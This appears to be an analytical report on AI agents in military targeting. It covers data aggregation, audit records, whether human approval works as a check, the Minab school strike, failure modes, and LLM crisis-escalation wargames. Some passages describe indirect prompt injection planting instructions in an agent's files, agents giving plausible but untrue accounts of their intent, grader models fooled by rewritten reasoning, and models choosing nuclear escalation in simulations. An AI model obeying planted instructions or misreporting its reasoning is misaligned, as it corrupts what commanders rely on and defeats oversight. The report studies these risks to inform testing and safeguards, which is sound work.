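A convoy's route, a bridge's weight limit and a fuel order might each be harmless to share. Together they could reveal where and on which night a brigade will cross a river. Software that gives combined information the strictest label among its sources would still mark this combination as shareable, because each source is.

*TACTICS* (2015), which describes a research project on coalition networks, called finding such combinations of data "a substantial research challenge". Eleven years later, Booth and colleagues were still asking how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. Agents make the problem more pressing because much of their work is combining data. The 179 sources that Maven used at Central Command in 2024 form 15,931 possible pairs and far more groups of three.

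Officials could list the combinations of data they already know to be dangerous, but the list would miss new ones. They could restrict how many kinds of data one agent may combine, which would make it less useful for finding targets. A second model could review each product before release, though a machine would then still be deciding what to share.

### What the records leave out

An access log can show that an officer approved a strike at 14:06 without showing why. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that several agents working together can leave fragmented records that hide which of them caused an error. If an intruder has taken over a trusted agent, the log may look normal. Investigators can't rely on rerunning the agent either, because it may act differently on the same instructions.

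Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep an unalterable record of their actions and intent, linked to the human authorisation. Protecting the log from alteration is worthwhile, but it can't supply information that nobody recorded. An agent's statement of its intent is also model output, and may be a plausible story rather than the real cause of its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate sensibly recommends comparing such statements with what the agent did, and having agents cite the source of each important part of an answer.

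A useful record of the Polish strike would include what was on the officer's screen, which sources the officer opened and which other vehicles the agent had ruled out. Keeping all this takes storage, and the volume can make the important entries hard to find. But without a record of the vehicles it ruled out, an investigator could check the agent's choice only against the evidence the agent presented.

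### Where the guidance stops

The US guidance on agent identity contains little about targeting. NIST's proposed project covers office work, cybersecurity and software development. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the project's discussion paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project was still collecting comments in November. Its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses the term "SI", for super intelligence, but the intended uses haven't expanded to weapons.

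The allied guidance, which the NSA co-wrote, is stricter. In May 2026 it advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The following month, the Pentagon launched Agent Network for targeting. The Pentagon may have added unpublished safeguards, but nominating targets meets neither condition.

The Australian Signals Directorate says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs human approval. This recommendation would still be useful in a targeting network. For example, if a commander wanted an analyst to sign off every merger of two reports, the network could block any nomination that lacked a signature. But it couldn't verify that the analyst had compared the reports before signing.

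## Does human approval work as a check?

A signature on a strike order shows that a person approved the strike, but that person may have had no realistic chance of noticing a mistake. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that they were worried about speed. A lack of time is one of several things that can make an approval worthless.

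### What a real check needs

An approval is a real check if the person would probably notice a wrong target and could then stop the strike. That takes four things:

- Time: enough to open the sources behind a target as well as read the summary.
- Independent information: something to compare with the software's answer that doesn't come from the same model, image or database.
- Competence: enough skill to do the task unaided, and some knowledge of where the software tends to fail.
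- Practical freedom to refuse: a "no" has to stop the strike, and the officer has to be able to say it without being blamed for holding up the war.

An operator's authority to refuse doesn't make up for a lack of information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had full authority to refuse, but had almost nothing to judge by except the screen.

Small weaknesses also multiply. Suppose an officer opens the evidence for 80 per cent of the wrong targets, recognises the mistake in 80 per cent of those cases, and stops the strike in 80 per cent of the cases recognised. The share of wrong targets stopped is

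$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

The percentages are invented, but they show how an officer who does fairly well at every stage can still let half the mistakes through.

### Do people notice when the advice is wrong?

Davidovic objected that an agent may already have displaced the judgement that matters before anyone approves. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether people notice bad advice. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion when they reject a machine that deserves trust.

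The usual baseline is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

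People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a reviewer rely too much on AI. But only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions testing knowledge of AI correctly, so the group with the most background included few real experts.

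In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
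|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials with AI advice, easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) |

The last row is the relevant one for targeting. The rate in the row above it is roughly half as high because it includes trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake.

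The cadets clearly did better, but it's hard to say why. They knew more about AI, and they were also better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what they would get by guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

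Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust is the more common error. The numbers don't support that conclusion well. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. The count apparently includes trials in which cadets were already right and kept their answer.

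Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see the greater trust in the "extensively tested" adviser as well calibrated. It would be if that adviser had been more accurate, but in the experiment it was wrong as often as the other one. An army that tells its staff the software is well tested should expect them to question it less, whether or not the claim is true.

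Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The subjects were cadets, however, and a targeting officer's job probably makes errors more likely than the experiment did. The cadets committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the yellow box first. The advice was also wrong half the time. Earlier research they cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate, because they stop expecting mistakes. The experiment tested only whether people follow a wrong answer, not whether they fail to act when the software gives no warning.

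### Staff officers and a flawed plan

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the most relevant evidence on staff officers, which comes from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team on a course for theatre-level staff had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan.

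The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this about 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended it with "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. These officers had time, competence and complete freedom to reject the plan, but they had no plan of their own to compare it with, and the first one they saw shaped what they thought about next.

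In the second exercise, Army strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their proposals nor the AI's responses mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is inherently incapable of the inference needed in unprecedented situations. One omission by a 2024 model is too little evidence for so broad a claim, especially since the scenario didn't mention Taiwan and the strategists missed it too. The exercise does show that reviewers can overlook what is missing from a plan, just as analysts can overlook objects that Maven doesn't flag.

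The same students ended with a policy much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they weren't simply following it. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and there was no comparison group. Still, they advise people to think about a problem before consulting the AI, which fits the cadet experiment, where everyone had to do so and most resisted wrong advice. A targeting cell could do the same by having the analyst record what the object is before the software displays its label. This would take extra time on every target, so a busy cell might reserve it for strikes near civilians.

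### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Officers who described Lavender said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli-Palestinian news outlets, for an article published in April 2024. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent correct, and then approved wide use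 of the list.

If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have removed the women but left every man the software had wrongly marked. Spending longer on this check would not have caught those men, because it tested only the target's sex.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

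Some evidence comes from on-the-record statements rather than anonymous officers. In November 2023 the army's own website said Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine had since produced 100 in a day. In a recorded university talk that year, a data science chief from Israel's signals intelligence unit described a tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known Hamas members. He said that the unit had used it in the 2021 fighting and that people made the decisions.

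The talk is hard to reconcile with a blanket denial that the army predicts who is a militant. It doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a name in 2023 or 2024.

Whether human approval works as a check is still in dispute. Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. On their reading, the important choice was the level of confidence that commanders accepted under the rules of engagement. The two accounts are compatible, since commanders could have set a low threshold and some reviewers could also have rushed. The Post's article also relied heavily on interviews, so neither side has the evidence that would settle the matter, such as logs showing when reviewers opened each file and what they looked at, and no such logs are public.

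### How many seconds per target?

A rough calculation shows what different rates would leave for review. If $R$ people are on duty around the clock, $N$ targets arrive each day and $k$ people must check each one, the time per check is

$$t = \frac{86{,}400 \times R}{N \times k} \text{ seconds}$$

The table applies this to one officer who approves everything and to a team with ten reviewers on duty. The figures are illustrative, and they are generous because they assume no breaks, interruptions or shift handovers.

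| Targets per day | One officer approves all | Ten reviewers share them | Ten reviewers, two checks per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 4 min 14 s | 42 min | 21 min |
| 1,000 | 1 min 26 s | 14 min 24 s | 7 min 12 s |
| 3,000 | 29 s | 4 min 48 s | 2 min 24 s |
| 24,000 | 3.6 s | 36 s | 18 s |

The first rate is close to the later average in the US campaign in Iran, and the second is close to the rate on the campaign's first day. The third is the European general's ambition, and the last is the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, kept up for a whole day. None of these times is a record of what reviewers did, and staff had studied many of the first day's targets long before that day.

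The single officer who gives final approval is usually the bottleneck. Adding analysts gives each target more scrutiny, but the officer gets more time per target only if the force also divides the authority to approve. At 3,000 targets a day, an officer with 29 seconds for each can read a summary but has to trust whoever wrote it.

Careful review can also take less time than it seems. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work. Spending ten minutes on each takes about 6,170 hours, which 30 reviewers working 12 hours a day could finish in just over 17 days. The shorter review would save that team a little over two weeks.

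### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during the school day. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

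Other counts differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* puts the total at 168, including over 100 children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) attributes to Iranian state media a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, but ETV Bharat's *UN-Backed Experts Cite Possible US War Crimes In Iran Strikes* (2026) cites the same media for a total of 168. Somebody probably mistook the total for the number of children.

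The Pentagon has not published its investigation. In October, its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials, though anyone can view the satellite images.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026), a Greek account of a CNN investigation, says images show a single site in 2013 and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016. By 2018 the school had painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In December 2025, dozens of people were playing in the yard. The US military's main target database still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

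One American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. If that age is right, the images dated from around 2019, after the fence and the pitch had appeared, so either some of the images were older or nobody recognised what they showed.

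CNN's sources say the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged records that needed rechecking, and a senior officer had to approve adding a flagged site to the strike list. Commanders set the warnings aside because they wanted targets quickly. Analysts had been updating records before the war, but they started with mobile and more threatening targets, and fixed sites such as the school came later.

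On this account, the human approval step worked as designed. The software flagged a doubt and stopped for a senior officer's decision, and the officer approved the site anyway. A second approval would have helped only if the next officer had felt freer to refuse or had known something the first did not.

Civilian-harm specialists might have had new information, because they map the people and buildings around a target. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered staffing cuts that reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's reporters say it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. A specialist who opened a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of catching it, since the pitch and play markings were visible.

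### Did AI cause the strike?

No published evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a military site. People had classified the compound as military years earlier, and that old record went into Maven with the other potential targets. Officials say the site was one of the recommended targets for the first day, but they don't say whether an algorithm ranked it highly or people chose it. That is the fact most needed to assess Maven's role.

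The investigation reportedly blames people's reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The investigation and Palantir could both be right. If staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that someone had checked the record, they misunderstood what the software did, and it could still have worked exactly as the contract required.

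This account is in some tension with CNN's. In one account, staff relied on a warning that never came, while in the other, commanders dismissed the warnings they received. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development platform and not in Maven, or if different people saw them. The remedy depends on which account is closer to the truth, because better software would help staff who were waiting for a warning but would do little about commanders who ignored one.

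Speed was also a factor, since staff used Maven to cut much of the preparation of target lists from hours to several minutes. But lack of time on the day doesn't explain why the record was wrong, because the school had been visible for about a decade. Spending 20 minutes comparing each of the first day's 1,000 targets with a recent satellite image would have taken about 333 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 28 analysts. The United States chose when to start the war, so this much checking seems feasible.

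A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence and that the United States had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The accounts of an outdated record don't mention this intelligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the building was the intended target, but that doesn't mean the attackers knew it was a school. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so its view of what American officers knew is an inference from the outside.

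### The case for more automated checks

Even without AI, several layers of human review can fail together if they all rely on the same out-of-date information. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav military supply office. The embassy had moved in 1996, and none of the databases used to check the target had its new location. An intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

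In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after people misidentified the target. On the Vincennes, the crew overrode correct data from the ship's Aegis system. Anyone arguing against software in targeting has to compare it with staffs that make these mistakes, rather than with a careful officer who has plenty of time.

Software is well suited to some checks. A program can compare every target with the no-strike list, calculate the age of each image and search for conflicting records held by other agencies, as thoroughly for the thousandth target as for the first. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for signs that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it caught, how many it missed or how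 often it raised a false alarm.

How much such a function helps depends on its sources. If it checks only the main database, it can report that the Minab record is old, which the existing warnings apparently did. To find the school, it would need the 2019 remark from the separate system or a recent image. The Belgrade reviews had the same limitation, so a computer doing them would have made the same mistake in less time.

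Warnings also become less effective when there are too many of them. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry an "old data" flag and five of the 600 are now civilian buildings. An officer who dismisses every flag will be right more than 99 per cent of the time, and is likely to learn to ignore them. Software could reduce the number with a second test that compares old and new images and raises an alarm only where a fence, an entrance or a playground has appeared. The officer might then see 30 alarms instead of 600, each with a picture to look at.

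A force could also make some checks impossible to skip. The software could keep a fixed site off the strike list until an analyst had opened an image of it less than, say, 90 days old. This would be a hard constraint like those used in matching weapons to targets, and it has the same drawback, because it might block an urgent and legitimate strike when clouds have hidden the site for months. Letting a senior officer lift the block with a written reason would deal with that case, but it would rely on a senior officer's approval, which was the step that failed at Minab.

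The hardest problem is that each new check gives people another reason to relax. If staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect stale data before it had such a function, they will expect it more now. When the screen shows no warning, the software could have checked and found nothing, or it could have never checked. Displaying "last image checked: March 2019" beside the target would at least let staff tell which. Longer explanations may not help. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that make people verify the answer themselves do better.

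Armed forces could measure how often their reviewers catch faulty target nominations. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures and record how many the screeners catch. In exercises, a targeting staff could similarly be given nominations with known faults, such as a school still listed as a barracks, a radio report matched to the wrong truck, or a tractor labeled as a launcher. Comparing the share caught at 50 targets a day with the share caught at 1,000 would show how fast the staff can work before approval stops being a check. No armed force has published such a figure.

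## How do these systems fail, and can testing find the failures first?

Knowing how targeting software tends to fail helps both reviewers and testers. Its data may be old or mislabelled. It may be used in conditions unlike those in its training data, or an enemy may deceive it. One stage can pass a mistake to the next, and two opposing systems can react to each other faster than people can follow. Several of these failures can affect the same strike, and tests find some much more easily than others.

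### Old data and unfamiliar conditions

US forces struck the school in Minab based on a record that was years out of date. AI agents can add outdated information of their own, because many keep a memory of earlier work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When the watch changes, the agent passes on its inferences mixed in with the observations. An incoming officer might read "submarine, probably heading north" as something a sonar operator heard, when the agent had guessed it six hours earlier.

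Correcting the guess may not remove every copy, because the agent could already have included it in summaries and sent them to other agents. A program can find a stale record by checking its date, but this works for an agent's memory only if the agent recorded when it learned each item and from what source. Richard and colleagues report that few systems record this information.

Software can also misread fresh, correct data when conditions are unfamiliar. A detection model learns from example images and does worse on images that don't resemble them. Suppose a model finds 95 per cent of launchers on bare ground and 60 per cent in snow. If 5 per cent of the test images show snow, it finds about 93 per cent overall. In a winter campaign where 80 per cent of images show snow, the same model finds 67 per cent. Testers can catch this by reporting a separate score for each condition, but only for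 conditions somebody thought of beforehand.

### Deception

An ordinary accuracy score measures mistakes that happen by chance, but an enemy deliberately looks for them. Suppose one launcher in 1,000 has netting in a pattern that hides it from the software. Random tests may never include that launcher, so the score will look excellent, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every launcher.

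Language models have a further weakness because they receive both instructions and data as text. Someone can plant an instruction in a document, and an agent that retrieves the document may obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the format of incoming data doesn't help, since a planted sentence is valid text. An agent searching captured files for the missile truck might find a planted instruction to disregard a particular depot. It could also repeat the instruction in its report to a second agent, and researchers have demonstrated attacks that spread between models this way.

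Keeping the agent off the order channel, as described earlier, limits what a deceived agent can do, but the agent could still leave the depot out of its report.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose software handles each target in five stages: it detects a vehicle, merges the reports about it, identifies it, locates it and picks a weapon. Each stage is right 95 per cent of the time, and a mistake at one stage has no bearing on mistakes at the others. The chance that all five are right is

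$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so nearly a quarter of the results contain a mistake somewhere, even though every stage did well in its own test. Agents often take many more steps than five. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time.

Mistakes are often related, because the same fog, outdated record or faulty model can affect several stages at once. For example, if a system's stages are right 95 per cent of the time on average over nine clear days and one day of bad weather, they may all do worse on the bad day.

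| | Each stage right | All five stages right |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 99% | 95% |
| Bad day | 59% | 7% |
| Average over the ten days | 95% | 86% |

On the bad day almost every result contains a mistake, and an enemy can choose to move on that day. A commander who saw only the ten-day average would be reassured, because it is better than the 77 per cent for unrelated mistakes.

Agreement between sources is also much weaker evidence when their mistakes are related. If three sources each wrongly report a launcher 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three will be wrong at once in about one case in 8,000. If all three rely on the same detection model, that could happen as often as once in 20. Richard and colleagues warn that a group of agents built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason, and that tests of single agents can't reveal this.

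An early mistake can also cause later ones. If the merging stage attaches a military radio signal to a tractor, the evidence passed to the identification stage supports calling the tractor a launcher. Testing the identification stage alone would not have revealed this error, because the testers gave it correctly merged reports. The mistake may even look more convincing at each stage, because every agent that passes it on appears to have confirmed it.

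### Software reacting to software

Two opposing systems can trigger escalating responses from each other even if both work as designed. One side's software might answer an enemy radar by moving launchers into firing positions, and the other side's might treat the movement as preparation for an attack. If there is a response every five seconds and each is 20 per cent stronger than the move before it, the twelfth comes after a minute and is about nine times as strong as the original move. If each is 20 per cent weaker, the twelfth is only about 7 per cent as strong as the original.

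Speed determines whether anyone has time to telephone the other side or switch something off, but not whether the exchange grows or fades. Neither force can test for the problem on its own, because the outcome depends partly on settings in the enemy's software. Simulations therefore supply much of the public evidence, and the best-known ones put language models in charge of countries.

### Language models in simulated crises

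Most of this work began with a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models play countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models chose from 27 moves ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in some cases nuclear. In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

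In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models and longer games. Each game had two players, drawn from three models, who led rival nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

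At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the rate for each model over its 14 appearances, which include both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
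| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without time limits would have thought it cautious. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios, because different crises had different time limits, but the change is large.

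The high rates are partly due to how Payne set up the games. He rewarded players for gaining territory, told a rising power in some games that its opportunity might not come again, and described one leader as unpredictable in the instructions. He calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and no people played them for comparison. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed neighbours and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

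Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much lower rates with a different design. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, which makes the Donovan planning tool. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to make a single decision in each, choosing from five options that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. They put nine countries in the decision-maker's place, varied the wording and asked every question five times.

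Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using them in under 2 per cent of its answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices between the two players, and if each choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in roughly 47 per cent of games. The length of the games therefore explains part of the gap between the two studies, but the roles and incentives probably explain much of the rest.

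Jensen and colleagues also found the models inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, so two allied staffs working in different languages might get different advice about the same crisis.

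### Do these experiments apply to targeting?

In Maven, language models search reports, answer questions and help draft options, and a person orders the strike. Armed forces don't give the models a president's role. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but he added that models already shape what human strategists discuss. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice questions don't approximate real use either.

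The objection is sound for the escalation rates. How often a model threatens a nuclear strike while playing a cornered leader is weak evidence of whether it will mistake a tractor for a launcher. All the rates also come from particular versions that newer models have since replaced.

The inconsistency is more relevant, because a staff officer usually asks a question once and can't tell from the answer that a second run might have recommended something else. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which answers varied even at settings that users expect to give identical results. An officer could ask several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the advice is sound, since Gemini, the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often.

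Staffs also use models to play the enemy in exercises, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO Arctic wargame, found that AI adversaries could behave too rationally, giving too little weight to leaders' psychology and political volatility. A plan that works against such an opponent may fail against a frightened or reckless one.

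### What testers take for granted

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched Agent Network. Richard and colleagues examined what such testing can establish. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, most of them from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

The case for trusting a system can be divided into a claim, evidence and an argument connecting the two. The claim might be that an agent finds launchers reliably, and the evidence that it found 950 out of 1,000 in exercises. The argument has to give reasons to expect that the agent will perform in war as it did in the exercises. Using an agent mainly weakens this argument, so a force can run every required test, record good results and still know little about how the agent will behave in use.

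Established testing methods assume that testers can specify a system's behaviour in advance, that the system stays stable, that its parts indicate how the whole will behave, and that a person can supervise it. One of the paper's command scenarios challenges all four assumptions. Commanders give a planning agent a campaign objective, and it drafts courses of action over a long planning period. It keeps its earlier drafts in memory and revises them unprompted when the enemy moves. It also hands parts of the work to three other agents, which model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection.

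Testers can't try every case, so they sort cases into groups that should produce the same behaviour and test one from each. This works badly when an agent invents its own actions. In another of the scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between rear areas. It also proposes moving the main force's screening unit an hour before the main force attacks. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester who grouped them together could test only the harmless one and miss that the other would be disastrous.

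The planning agent's behaviour is unstable in two ways. Two staffs could give it identical information and get different plans, even if neither made a mistake. Its behaviour also changes over time as it accumulates memories. If a force certified the agent in March, by June it would have three more months of memories, but its software version number would be the same, so nothing would trigger a new test.

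The three specialised agents could each return a sound plan and still fail as a system. The supply plan might assume that a brigade is east of a river while the strike plan assumes it is west, and the conflict would appear only when the planning agent combines them. Models that resist attack separately can also be exploited together. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43 per cent of the time, but from either model alone less than 3 per cent of the time.

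Supervision gets harder because agents revise their proposals at their own pace, which leaves reviewers with the least time during the busiest periods. Richard and colleagues identify this weakness but don't assess the remedies, because that would require experiments with human participants, like those used to study automation bias.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on stability. Suppose testers run a system $n$ times and see no failures. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this at 5 per cent gives

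$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so after 300 clean runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In the earlier Patriot example, where the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million times, they would need about three million clean runs to show that the rate was no higher.

The formula assumes independent runs of one unchanging system. If an agent remembers each run, the 300 runs test 300 slightly different agents, each influenced by the runs before it. Clearing the memory before every run would make the formula valid again, but the result would then describe an agent with no memory, unlike the one used in the headquarters.

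### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They think testers can still support narrower claims if the methods for doing so mature. For an agent searching for the missile truck, these narrower claims might look as follows.

| Kind of claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A limited mission | The agent searches two named districts in daylight, using three named feeds |
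| A sound path to the answer | It opens the newest image before it nominates a vehicle |
| A rule that code enforces | Ordinary software blocks any proposal to bomb within 500 metres of a clinic |
| Measured variation | In 200 repeated searches, it nominated the same vehicle at least 190 times |

These would show a commander where the test results apply, which is more useful than a single accuracy score, but none of them would establish that the vehicle is a launcher. The enforced rule is probably the strongest because it holds even if the agent reasons badly, but it depends on an accurate record of where the clinic is.

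Checking an agent's path takes a lot of work because it may run to hundreds of steps. Testers can ask a second model to grade the steps, but in one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the grader's false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues recommend using such graders to decide which runs a person should review, not to certify a system.

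Some of the evidence can only come from use. A force could keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, feed it a sample of real inputs every week and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. If the answers diverge, the approval would lapse until someone had retested the agent. Richard and colleagues want approvals to carry expiry conditions and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. This is sensible, but nobody has worked out how much divergence should trigger a retest, and a force at war will be tempted to set the limit high.

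The review has limits. Secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers chose their experts through personal contacts, and they ran no tests, instead inferring the weaknesses from how agents work. Many of the remedies come from recent papers, and nobody has tried them in a military headquarters. The review is therefore good evidence that the public case for these systems is incomplete, but it gives little indication of whether any particular system is unsafe.

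### Ten Pentagon projects

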